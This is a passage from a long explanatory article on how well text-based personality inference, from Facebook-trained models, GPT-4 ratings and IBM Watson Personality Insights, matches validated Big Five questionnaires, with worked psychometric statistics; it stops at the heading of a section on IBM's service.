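# Inferring personality from text: how far automated services can replace validated questionnaires

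## What a personality questionnaire measures and what a substitute must show

Some software estimates personality from a person's writing or a transcript of their speech. IBM sold such a service, Watson Personality Insights, until December 2021, and other vendors and general-purpose language models now do similar work. Researchers usually judge these estimates against a personality questionnaire, in which people rate how well statements describe them. How far the software can replace questionnaires therefore depends partly on the quality of the questionnaires, which are good but imperfect.

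### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

Most personality research describes people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The list came more from everyday language than from a theory. Psychologists collected the adjectives people use to describe one another, asked volunteers to rate themselves on them, and ran factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (Calefato and Lanubile, 2021) recounts that several independent teams using different questionnaires repeatedly found five groups. The labels still vary (IBM called neuroticism "emotional range"), but the traits are fairly easy to match.

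| Trait | Low scorers tend to be | High scorers tend to be | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | conventional, wary of novelty | curious, keen on new experiences | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | impulsive, careless | organised, dependable | "Get chores done right away" |
| Extraversion | reserved, solitary | outgoing, talkative | "Start conversations" |
| Agreeableness | cold, critical | warm, cooperative | "Sympathize with others' feelings" |
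| Neuroticism | calm, stable | anxious, easily upset | "Get stressed out easily" |

The sample items come from a 50-item questionnaire in the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), and ten statements count towards each trait. Some statements describe a low level of the trait, as "Don't talk a lot" does for extraversion, so the scorer reverses their ratings by subtracting them from 6.

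Suppose a woman gives "Start conversations" a 4, "Don't talk a lot" a 2 and "Keep in the background" a 3. After the last two ratings are reversed, her scores are 4, 4 and 3, which add up to 11 out of 15, or an average of 3.67 per item. The full extraversion scale is scored the same way, with ten items.

The reversed items guard against yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with any statement. On a scale with five items in each direction, someone who answers 4 to everything averages 3.0 per item, the midpoint. The original Big Five Inventory (BFI), one of the most used questionnaires, had eight openness items in one direction and two in the other, so the same person would have scored 3.6 and looked mildly open-minded. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017), corrected this imbalance with a 60-item revision that has six items in each direction for every trait.

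A score of 3.67 is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score. In Soto and John's internet sample of 1,000 adults, extraversion averaged 3.23 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.80. A person who scored 4.03 would be one standard deviation above the average, and higher than about 84% of the sample if the scores follow a bell curve. Nearly everything that follows concerns this relative standing.

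### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. If a hundred students fill in a questionnaire in March and again in May, and their order from most to least extraverted stays nearly the same, the retest correlation is close to 1. If the second order is unrelated to the first, it is close to 0. Psychologists also check whether the items within a scale correlate with one another, usually with a coefficient called alpha. For the BFI-2, Soto and John report an average alpha of 0.87 and an average retest correlation of 0.80 over eight weeks. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) cites similar retest correlations for other Big Five questionnaires, from 0.67 to 0.85 depending on the trait and the questionnaire.

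The same idea applies to software, with some new things to hold constant. For example, a program should give a résumé the same score whether it is submitted as a PDF or as plain text, and auditors of hiring tools have tested for this.

How much reliability is enough depends on the use. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) uses the thresholds of the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, who accept 0.80 for comparing groups but want at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. With a reliability of 0.80, the typical random error in one person's score is √(1 − 0.80), or about 0.45 standard deviations. At 0.90 it is still 0.32. The BFI-2, a well-made research questionnaire, falls somewhat short of the standard for individual decisions. It would be odd to require 0.90 of text inference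 but not of the questionnaire, though the higher threshold does apply to a vendor who chooses to sell scores for hiring.

A measure can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A program that scored extraversion by counting the letters in a person's surname would give that person the same score every time. Validity concerns what the score means, and there are several kinds of evidence for it.

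Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait. If people who score as extraverted on one questionnaire also do so on another, both are probably measuring the same trait. Novikov and colleagues put the usual correlation between Big Five questionnaires at 0.6 to 0.9. Soto and John's correlations for the BFI-2 range from an average of 0.72 with the NEO PI-R, a long commercial questionnaire, to 0.92 with the original BFI. The 0.92 is a little inflated because the two versions share many items.

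Discriminant validity is evidence that a score for one trait is not mostly a score for another. A text program whose extraversion score correlates 0.5 with a questionnaire's extraversion scale and also 0.5 with its openness scale has not isolated extraversion. For the BFI-2 and the other questionnaires, correlations between different traits averaged 0.21 in absolute value, far below those for matching traits.

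Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test, for instance whether people with high conscientiousness scores in September hand in more of their coursework by December. Soto and John tested how well the BFI-2 predicted 20 outcomes, including power-seeking behaviour, well-being and how likeable peers found the person. On average, the five trait scores together explained 27% of the differences between people on an outcome, equivalent to a combined correlation of about 0.5. Many of the outcomes were also self-reports, so part of the agreement may reflect how people describe themselves rather than how they behave.

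### Several traits, several methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) presents a way to examine convergence and discrimination together. It starts from the premise that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Yea-saying is a method effect in questionnaires, and a cheerful style might similarly raise several trait scores at once in text. To separate trait from method, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

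Here is an invented case, with reliabilities in parentheses.

| | Questionnaire extraversion | Questionnaire conscientiousness | Text extraversion | Text conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire extraversion | (0.87) | | | |
| Questionnaire conscientiousness | 0.20 | (0.87) | | |
| Text extraversion | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Text conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

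Campbell and Fiske first look for clear agreement between methods on the same trait. The program passes, with correlations of 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 for conscientiousness. They then check whether those correlations are higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods, which here are 0.15 and 0.35. Extraversion passes because 0.40 is higher than both. Conscientiousness fails because the program's conscientiousness score correlates more strongly with questionnaire extraversion (0.35) than with questionnaire conscientiousness (0.30).

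A harder test is whether the same trait measured by two methods correlates more strongly than two different traits measured by one method. The program does badly on this test. Its two scores correlate 0.70 with each other, while the questionnaire's two scales correlate 0.20, so the program probably mostly measures some general feature of the writing. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, but two traits provide hardly any pattern to compare.

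The problem shows up in the other cells of the table. If the developers had published only the 0.30 for conscientiousness, the result would have looked like a modest success.

Campbell and Fiske's real examples were often worse than this one. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test scored the same four traits. Peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16. Peer ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, which suggests that the children mostly had one overall opinion of each classmate.

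Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Scores inferred from text should therefore agree with a questionnaire less closely than a second questionnaire does. Two questionnaires are similar methods because the same person rates similar statements with the same habits and blind spots, and this accounts for some of the 0.6 to 0.9 correlation between them. Ratings by someone who knows the person are a more independent check. Soto and John compared 184 people's own BFI-2 scores with those from a peer and found correlations of 0.69 for extraversion, 0.63 for neuroticism, 0.53 for conscientiousness, 0.51 for agreeableness and 0.42 for openness.

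### How text inference works in outline

A developer starts with people who have supplied both text and questionnaire scores. A program turns each person's text into numbers. Word-list methods count words in categories fixed in advance, such as negative emotion words or first-person pronouns, while open-vocabulary methods use whichever words and phrases correlate with a trait in the data. The developer then fits a statistical model that weights these numbers to match the questionnaire scores as closely as possible, and applies it to new people who have supplied only text. General-purpose language models can rate a trait on request without this training (zero-shot scoring), but checking whether their ratings are right still requires people who have supplied both text and questionnaire scores.

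Štajner and Yenikent (2020), in *A Survey of Automatic Personality Detection from Texts*, credit Argamon and colleagues with the first system for detecting personality from text, in 2005. It used the frequencies of 675 function words and word categories in students' essays to sort the writers into two classes on extraversion and on neuroticism. It was right 58% of the time on each trait, which gives an idea of the difficulty.

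A model's accuracy has to be measured on people whose data were not used to train it. A flexible model with thousands of word counts can fit the quirks of its training group almost perfectly without finding any pattern that holds for other people. Developers therefore set some people's data aside, ideally as a validation group for choosing between versions of the model and a test group for a single final test. Of the 220 papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed, only 20% stated that they had kept training, validation and test data separate.

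In the studies that did, the credible upper limits for the correlation between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. These figures cover text and other digital records, and the review predates today's language models. The correlations are poor compared with those from another questionnaire. Compared with those from a peer who knows the person, they are similar for openness and much lower for extraversion. The strangers also need to resemble the training group, because Novikov and colleagues found that text models do substantially worse on kinds of text they were not trained on, though still better than chance.

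### What a correlation means for one person

A substitute for a questionnaire should at least agree with it about as well as another questionnaire would, distinguish between the traits, and give stable scores. The difference between a correlation of 0.45 and one of 0.8 is large when assessing a single person.

One simple way to see this is to ask how often the text score and the questionnaire put a person on the same side of the median, that is, in the same half of the population. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve jointly (a bivariate normal distribution), the chance is

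1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. To see why, put both scores on a scale with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and write the questionnaire score as r·t + √(1 − r²)·e, where t is the text score and e is unrelated noise. A plot of t against e is a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. The people who are above the median on both measures fill a wedge of that cloud with an angle of 90° plus arcsin(r), so their share is that angle divided by 360°. The people below the median on both fill a wedge of the same size. At r = 0.5 each wedge is 120°, a third of the circle, and the two together make 67%.

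The term √(1 − r²) is the spread in questionnaire scores among people with the same text score, as a fraction of the spread in the whole population. The last column below uses it to give the range that would contain the questionnaire scores of 95% of people whose text score is one standard deviation above average, at the 84th percentile.

| Correlation | Same side of the median | Remaining spread | Likely questionnaire percentile |
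|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 61% | 0.94 | 6th to 99th |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.87 | 12th to 99th |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.60 | 35th to 98th |
| 0.90 | 86% | 0.44 | 52nd to 96th |

If a service's text-based scores correlate 0.33 with questionnaire scores, they place 61 people in a hundred on the correct side of the questionnaire median, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Among people with the same text-based score, the spread of questionnaire scores is still 94% of the spread among people in general. An employer who reads "84th percentile for extraversion" in a report from such a service therefore knows very little about what that applicant would score on a questionnaire. Even a correlation of 0.80 would put one person in five on the wrong side of the median.

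Part of any shortfall comes from unreliability. If the random errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 and a text score with a reliability of 0.90, the maximum is √0.72, or about 0.85, even if both measure exactly the same trait. Correcting for unreliability is worthwhile, but it doesn't make weak correlations strong. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by √0.80, to allow for random error in the questionnaire, raises it only to 0.50.

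Correlations can also miss errors because they depend on how people rank. They would not change if a program scored everyone a full point too high. Some developers therefore report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual scores. But a program can have a low MAE without distinguishing between people. On the five-point BFI-2 extraversion scale, a program that ignored the text and gave everyone the average score of 3.23 would be off by an average of only about 0.64 points, assuming scores follow a bell curve. An MAE is hard to interpret without that baseline.

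Text scores compare groups more reliably than individuals, because random errors cancel when averaged over many people. Suppose one group of 1,000 people is half a standard deviation more extraverted on the questionnaire than another group of 1,000, and a text score correlates 0.33 with the questionnaire. If one person is picked from each group, the person from the more extraverted group will have the higher text score only about 55% of the time. But the groups' average text scores differ by about 0.165 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.045, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher could reliably tell which group is more extraverted, though the gap would appear to be about a third of its size on the questionnaire.

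Errors cancel out across a group only if they differ at random from person to person. If one group wrote technical emails and the other wrote holiday posts, and technical vocabulary lowers extraversion scores, then all the email writers' scores are biased downward, and a larger sample does not correct this.

### When the questionnaire is the one that is wrong

So far the questionnaire has been treated as the truth, but it has known weaknesses. The most familiar is faking, which means answering to make oneself look good. The IPIP instructions include a promise of confidentiality to discourage this, but an employer who uses the answers to choose between applicants can hardly promise the same.

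People also have limited knowledge of themselves, and they judge themselves against the people around them. Štajner and Yenikent give the example of an introverted person who feels extraverted because their friends are even more introverted. The IPIP instructions ask respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, but that standard still depends on whom each respondent knows.

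A model trained on self-reports inherits these errors, which is the criterion problem. Random errors do limited harm because they tend to average out over thousands of training cases, and a model's scores could in principle be less noisy than the answers it was trained on. Systematic errors are more serious. If people who like to look good rate themselves as conscientious and also write in a polished style, the model will learn that polish indicates conscientiousness and will agree with the questionnaire for the wrong reason. *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the choice of "ground truth" as a validity question of its own.

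A model could be trained on other people's ratings instead of self-reports, but this changes what it predicts. Novikov and colleagues note that strangers who rate the same person agree with each other, but much less with the person's own account. A model trained on strangers' ratings therefore predicts the impression someone makes, which may be what a sales manager wants to know but isn't what the questionnaire measures.

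When a text score and a questionnaire give different results for someone, either could be wrong. Deciding which is more accurate takes independent evidence, such as ratings by close acquaintances, recorded behaviour or later job performance. If the text score predicted these better than the questionnaire did, a low correlation between the two would be weak evidence against the text score. Novikov and colleagues found little research of this kind. The few results available to them suggested that predicted traits are less stable over time and harder to tell apart than self-reported ones, and the evidence on links to outside variables was mixed. A vendor may still be right to blame the questionnaire for a low correlation, but needs to support that claim with independent evidence, because random scores would also correlate poorly with the questionnaire.

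## Facebook posts: models trained on people who also took a questionnaire

Facebook has offered close to ideal conditions for inferring personality from text. Between 2007 and 2012, about 4.5 million people installed myPersonality, a Facebook application that let users take real psychological questionnaires and see their results. More than 70,000 of them took its Big Five questionnaire and shared at least 1,000 words of status updates, the short posts that go out to all of a user's friends. No earlier project had both questionnaire scores and large samples of everyday writing from nearly as many people.

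### From word lists to open vocabulary

Earlier researchers often worked with students. Pennebaker and King (1999) used the word-list program LIWC to compare students' writing with their questionnaire scores. Students high in neuroticism wrote "I" and "me" more often, and extraverted students used more words like "great" and "happy". The correlations were modest, but many reappeared in later studies.

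The essays corpus, which grew out of this work, holds texts by 2,467 psychology students who spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came into their heads. It became a standard benchmark, though an awkward one. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025) notes that students in different years took different questionnaires, and that the usual "high" and "low" labels compare each student only with that year's group.

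Yarkoni (2010) studied blogs instead of essays. According to *Am I who I say I am?*, he correlated LIWC categories with the Big Five scores of 694 bloggers, and for 406 bloggers he also looked at single words. The single words revealed links that the categories had missed. For example, agreeable bloggers wrote "hug" more often, and LIWC has no category for physical affection. But most words are rare, and with 406 people he found only 13 that correlated reliably with conscientiousness.

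An open-vocabulary method needs many people and is of little use on a sample the size of a typical psychology experiment. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) searched the myPersonality posts for words and phrases that men and women use at different rates, then repeated the search on random subsets of users. They found none with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000.

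In the full sample of about 75,000 people, the words associated with each trait mostly made sense. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you", while introverts wrote "computer", "reading" and, less predictably, "anime". People high in neuroticism wrote "sick of" and "depressed", and emotionally stable people mentioned beaches, church and team sports. People low in openness used shorthand such as "2day" and "ur".

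Schwartz and colleagues then trained models on three quarters of the users and tested them on the rest. Models using LIWC categories reached correlations of 0.21 to 0.29 with the questionnaire, and open-vocabulary models reached 0.31 to 0.42. The open-vocabulary models did clearly better for every trait, and adding LIWC categories did not improve them. Štajner and Yenikent judge that the move to large social media datasets did not raise performance much over older methods, which is fair if the models are measured against a questionnaire, but less so if they are compared with word lists on the same posts.

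### How the model turns posts into a score

Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) ran the fullest test of the method in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*. They trained on 66,732 myPersonality users and tested on another 4,824. The average user had written 4,107 words and was 23 years old, and 63% were women.

Their program first splits each person's posts into words, counting emoticons, strings of punctuation and spellings like "omg" as words too. It then looks for phrases of two or three words that occur far more often than chance. Suppose "happy" is one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000. If people combined words at random, "happy birthday" would turn up about once in two million words. If it actually turns up once in 2,500, that is 800 times as often, and the program keeps it as a phrase. (The formal measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm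 of that ratio.)

Park and colleagues kept the 24,530 words and phrases that at least 1% of users had written. For each word or phrase, they calculated its share of everything a person wrote and recorded whether the person ever used it (1 or 0).

Another procedure, latent Dirichlet allocation, groups words into 2,000 topics according to which words appear in the same posts. It has no information about who wrote a post or how they scored. One of the topics includes "human", "spiritual", "existence", "reality" and "universe". A person's use of a topic is

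Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

where the sum runs over all words. If "spiritual" makes up 0.2% of a woman's words and belongs to this topic with probability 0.6, and "reality" makes up 0.1% with probability 0.3, those two words contribute 0.0012 + 0.0003 = 0.0015. (These numbers are invented.) Topics help because someone who writes "existence" and someone who writes "universe" get credit for much the same interest.

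All this yields 51,060 numbers per person, many of them redundant or irrelevant. Park and colleagues dropped those with little or no correlation with the trait. They compressed the rest into 5,106 with principal component analysis, which merges numbers that rise and fall together. Ridge regression then finds a weight for each of these by minimising

Σ (questionnaire score − predicted score)² + λ Σ (weight)²

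The first sum is the squared error over everyone in the training group. The second penalises large weights, so the model can't fit one unusual person by giving a rare feature an enormous weight. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Each trait has its own model, and once the weights are fixed, scoring a new person takes seconds.

### How the scores compared with questionnaires and friends

Park and colleagues also had ratings by a Facebook friend for 745 of the held-out users. The table shows the text scores alongside those ratings.

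| Trait | Text score and self-report | Friend's rating and self-report | Text scores six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Neuroticism | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The average correlation between the models' predictions and self-report was 0.38. At that level, the two would place about 62 people in 100 on the same side of the median. Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires, which users could take in versions of different lengths. The correlation averaged 0.34 among people who had answered 20 items and 0.41 among those who had answered 100, but was no higher among the 348 people who had taken a 336-item version.

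Among these 745 people, the text scores agreed with self-report at 0.39 on average and the friends' ratings at 0.32, but the difference was statistically significant only for openness. The friends were also at a disadvantage because they rated each trait with only two items. Their average is well below the 0.42 to 0.69 that Soto and John found for peers using the full BFI-2. More usefully, the two sources complement each other, since averaging the text score with the friend's rating raised agreement with self-report to 0.45.

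Park and colleagues tested how stable the scores were over time by comparing the same people's posts from different six-month periods, using only people who had written at least 1,000 words in each. Scores from neighbouring periods correlated 0.70 on average, and scores from the first and last periods correlated 0.61. These correlations are good for a measure of this kind and close to the usual retest figures for Big Five questionnaires, but they are too low for decisions about individuals.

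Discriminant validity was weaker. Ignoring sign, the average correlation between different traits was 0.29 in the text scores and 0.19 in the questionnaire. Each text score correlated more strongly with its own questionnaire trait (at least 0.35) than with any other questionnaire trait (at most 0.18), so the method passes the Campbell and Fiske check that the invented program in the first section failed. It does less well on their harder check, because text conscientiousness and text agreeableness correlated 0.44 with each other, more than either correlated with its own questionnaire scale. In the questionnaire, those two traits correlated only 0.17.

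Park and colleagues suggest that this happens because some of the same words predict both traits. People who write "great" and "wonderful" get higher scores on both, and people who write "damn" and "bullshit" get lower scores on both. The researchers could have removed the shared words, but they expected that to lower the agreement with self-report, which they had set out to maximise.

### Links to life outside the questionnaire

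Park and colleagues correlated the questionnaire scores and the text scores with 14 outside measures, including life satisfaction, impulsiveness, recent illness, political views and the friends' ratings. The two correlations had the same sign in 60 of the 70 pairs, and in most of the other pairs they were close to zero. But the text scores usually correlated more weakly with the outside measures. Neuroticism correlated −0.46 with life satisfaction when measured by questionnaire and −0.19 when inferred from text. Conscientiousness correlated −0.43 with impulsiveness by questionnaire and −0.10 from text.

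This comparison favours the questionnaire, because most of the outside measures were also self-reports. The number of Facebook friends was instead taken from the user's profile, and on that measure extraversion inferred from text did slightly better than the questionnaire (0.23 against 0.18). A single measure is weak evidence, though, and this one comes from the same website as the posts.

Liberal and conservative users rated themselves as equally agreeable (a correlation of −0.01), yet the text model gave liberals lower agreeableness scores (−0.19). Even with a large sample, a researcher who used these scores to compare the two groups would report a difference that the questionnaire doesn't show.

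Another response to imperfect agreement is to derive traits from the language itself instead of trying to predict questionnaire scores. In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) ran a factor analysis on the words of 49,139 Facebook users and extracted five new traits. These often predicted income, intelligence test scores and Facebook Likes better than the questionnaire's Big Five did, and were nearly as stable over time. They are interesting as measures in their own right, but they can't substitute for a Big Five questionnaire because they correlate only partly with the Big Five.

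### The study that used Likes

In probably the best-known result from myPersonality, Youyou and colleagues (2015) reported that a computer judged people's personality more accurately than their friends did. The computer's predictions came from Facebook Likes, as *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* explains when describing its reuse of them. The result is therefore not evidence about text, though people sometimes cite it as such.

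A model based on Likes starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each thing a user can like, such as a band, a book or a website. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) compressed a table of about 55,000 Likes into 100 components and used them to predict traits. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the predictions had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with the questionnaire, about as high as those for predictions from posts.

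But millions of people choose their Likes from the same set of options, and a given Like means the same thing whoever clicks it. Emails, résumés and interview transcripts contain nothing comparable. The finding that models using Likes outperformed friends therefore does not carry over to services that read text. For those services, the nearest evidence is Park and colleagues' uneven comparison with two-item ratings.

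### Later models and a misleading 0.66

*Hierarchical Modeling for User Personality Prediction* (Lynn, Balasubramanian and Schwartz, 2020) reported correlations between 0.54 and 0.66 using neural networks, which look like a large advance on Park and colleagues' results.

The network is designed around the idea that some posts reveal more about personality than others. It reads each post word by word and builds a summary that gives some words more weight, a technique called attention. It then weights the posts in the same way to build a summary of the person. For example, it learned to give weight to posts about exams and job interviews when estimating conscientiousness. When two personality psychologists compared sets of high-weight and low-weight posts, they picked the high-weight set as more informative 75% of the time for openness and agreeableness. For the other traits, their choices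 were close to chance.

The numbers are higher mainly because Lynn and colleagues corrected them for measurement error. They divided each observed correlation by 0.73, the square root of the product of two reliabilities (0.70 and 0.77). With the same correction, Park and colleagues' older model scores between 0.52 and 0.63 on the same 1,943 people. Combining the neural network with the older model raised scores by about 0.025 on average. The neural network alone scored roughly the same as the older model.

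Without the correction, the new results are between 0.39 and 0.48. Anyone who uses the model gets scores that contain errors, so the uncorrected figures are the relevant ones for judging whether it can replace a questionnaire. Corrected and uncorrected figures are easy to confuse. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.54 to 0.63 for a test group of 1,943 Facebook users next to 0.30 to 0.46 for one of 4,824, without mentioning a correction.

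One successor to Lynn and colleagues' work, *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (2025), adapts the approach to long interviews. In meta-analyses, which pool results across studies, typical performance is lower than that of the best Facebook models. According to *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4*, Moreno and colleagues (2021) found average correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 over 23 studies of written language, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found 0.29 to 0.40 over 26. Park and colleagues' result is thus near the top of the usual range, and even the best later result on the same data is within the upper limits of 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues considered credible.

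### Language models with no training on questionnaires

All of these models needed tens of thousands of people with known scores. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) tested whether a general-purpose language model could infer personality without such data. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates, in batches of 20, from each of 1,000 myPersonality users who had answered all 100 items. They prompted the models to return only a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait, then averaged the ratings over batches and over three repetitions.

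On average, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated 0.27 with self-report, and GPT-4's correlated 0.31. The highest correlation for any single trait was 0.33, for openness. The next table compares GPT-4 with the trained models.

| Trait | Word lists (Schwartz and colleagues) | Open vocabulary (Park and colleagues, 100-item group) | Neural network plus open vocabulary (Lynn and colleagues, uncorrected) | GPT-4, zero-shot (Peters and Matz) |
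|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

That test slightly understates how well the word lists perform, because it included people who had taken shorter questionnaires. Even so, GPT-4 did roughly as well as a model trained on word lists, and it needed no training data. It did much worse than the models trained on Facebook users' own scores.

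Both versions also rated users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves, so a single score taken at face value would mislead.

Errors also differed by gender. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4 rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism. Peters and Matz's test statistics imply that the gap in agreeableness was about 0.15 standard deviations on the questionnaire and about 0.9 in GPT-4's ratings. They also imply a gap in neuroticism of about 0.4 on the questionnaire, which did not appear in GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4's ratings were further from self-report for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and for women on extraversion.

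However, GPT-4 ranked people about equally well among men and among women, as measured by correlations with self-report. The distorted gap between men and women affects applications that compare people of both sexes, as most hiring would.

The evidence on age is less consistent. For older users, GPT-3.5 made larger errors on openness and conscientiousness but smaller errors on agreeableness. GPT-4 showed no such differences. Peters and Matz could not tell whether the biases came from the models' training or from real differences in how openly people write about themselves.

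A slightly newer model, GPT-4o, did no better on other text. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, its best correlations on the essays corpus were between 0.25 and 0.29. On tweets by 294 people, with at most 100 tweets each, the correlations for most traits were lower, and the one for openness was not positive. The model gave a confidence value with each estimate, but these values stayed fairly high even when the researchers cut the tweets down until the correlation was near zero, so they were not useful for spotting poor estimates. All three language models are now outdated, and current ones may do better on the same posts.

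### Embeddings of Reddit posts

Language models can also replace word counts. Internally, they turn a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that reflects its meaning, and a developer can train a smaller model to predict traits from those numbers. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues did this in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025), using 935,102 posts from Reddit, a discussion site. The posts came from a pool of 1,568 users with known Big Five scores.

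With OpenAI's embeddings, the average squared error was 526.9 for scores on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-4o rated the same posts without training, the error was 765.6. Maharjan and colleagues describe this as a 45% improvement, but the trained model's error was 31% lower (GPT-4o's was 45% higher). It is unclear how much of the gap reflects better judgment of personality. A trained model learns the average and spread of the scores in its dataset. GPT-4o gave ratings from 1 to 5 without that information, so it could rank people fairly well and still have a large squared error.

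In a second test, the trained model classified each post's writer as above or below the median score. Given one post from each half, it would rank the two correctly about 82% of the time. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.7. These posts averaged 90 words, whereas Park and colleagues got a correlation of 0.41 from about 4,000 words.

The way Maharjan and colleagues split their data probably explains the 82%. They treated every post as an independent sample, labelled with its author's score, and divided the dataset 80:10:10 into training, validation and test sets. With about 600 posts per author, a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and test sets. The model could then do well by linking an author's favourite subjects to that author's score, which would not help with a stranger. Unless they kept each author's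 posts in a single set, the 82% is not comparable with the Facebook results.

The psychometric checks are inconclusive. Maharjan and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alphas between 0.57 and 0.66, below the usual minimum of 0.70. For convergent validity, they correlated the embeddings with LIWC categories and found, for example, a correlation of 0.63 between one component and political words in the neuroticism analysis. This shows that embeddings contain the information in word lists, but it doesn't show agreement with a second measure of neuroticism.

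### Why Facebook posts suit the method

Park and colleagues explain their model's success using the psychologist David Funder's account of how people judge personality. In his account, a person can judge a trait accurately only if relevant cues are available and the person notices them and uses them correctly.

Availability depends partly on how much a person has written. Everyone in the Facebook studies had written at least 1,000 words, and most had written several thousand over months or years, so a bad week had little influence on the whole. A 300-word cover letter provides far less text. Peters and Matz found that agreement rose with the number of posts, though most of the gain came well before the full 200.

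Status updates are relevant to personality because they are largely about the writer's own life. They are also written for friends who would notice a false picture. Someone who goes to parties every weekend will probably mention it on Facebook, but their work emails might contain no trace of it.

A model needs a large training group to learn from rare cues. Both "fucking" and "depression" are associated with neuroticism, but people write "depression" far less often, so a model needs many more examples to learn how strongly that word predicts the trait.

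Some of the accuracy may come from inferring users' age, which is easier than inferring personality and which an employer usually knows already. Schwartz and colleagues' features also predicted age, with a correlation of 0.84, and gender, with 92% accuracy. Older users rate themselves as more conscientious. In Peters and Matz's sample, predicting conscientiousness only from whether a user was in the older or younger half would have given a correlation of about 0.22. Inferring age was not the main source of GPT-4's accuracy, because its correlations barely changed when Peters and Matz adjusted for age group. It could contribute more to the accuracy of the trained models.

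The training and test posts came from the same website, the same years and the same mostly young population, which is the condition hardest to reproduce elsewhere. The meaning of a word depends on the setting. Schwartz and colleagues borrow the example of "crude", which is negative in a student essay and neutral in a report on the oil industry. People also write differently in different settings. *PsychAdapter*, which trains language models to write like people with given traits, produced coarse language for disagreeable Twitter users and much politer language for disagreeable bloggers. A model that had learned to detect disagreeableness from swearing would miss those bloggers. Park and colleagues warn that their model needs new validation before anyone applies it to tweets, or even to other kinds of writing on Facebook.

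Later research has made the most progress by changing the kind of text it analyzes. Gu and colleagues asked people to describe their depression and worry in their own words, then trained models to predict their scores on standard rating scales. On 145 new participants, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.79. The traits and population differ from those in the Facebook studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. These participants knew what the researchers wanted to find out and wrote about it, so the method is closer to a questionnaire with open-ended questions than to inferring personality from whatever someone happened to write.

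## IBM Watson Personality Insights: how it was built and what accuracy IBM reported

Unlike the Facebook models, which came from research projects, IBM's Watson Personality Insights was a commercial product. A customer's program sent it text over the internet and received scores for the writer's personality. IBM opened the service to general use in February 2015, according to the vendor Courseplay. IBM published some evidence on its accuracy, most of it from Twitter users.

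### What customers sent and received

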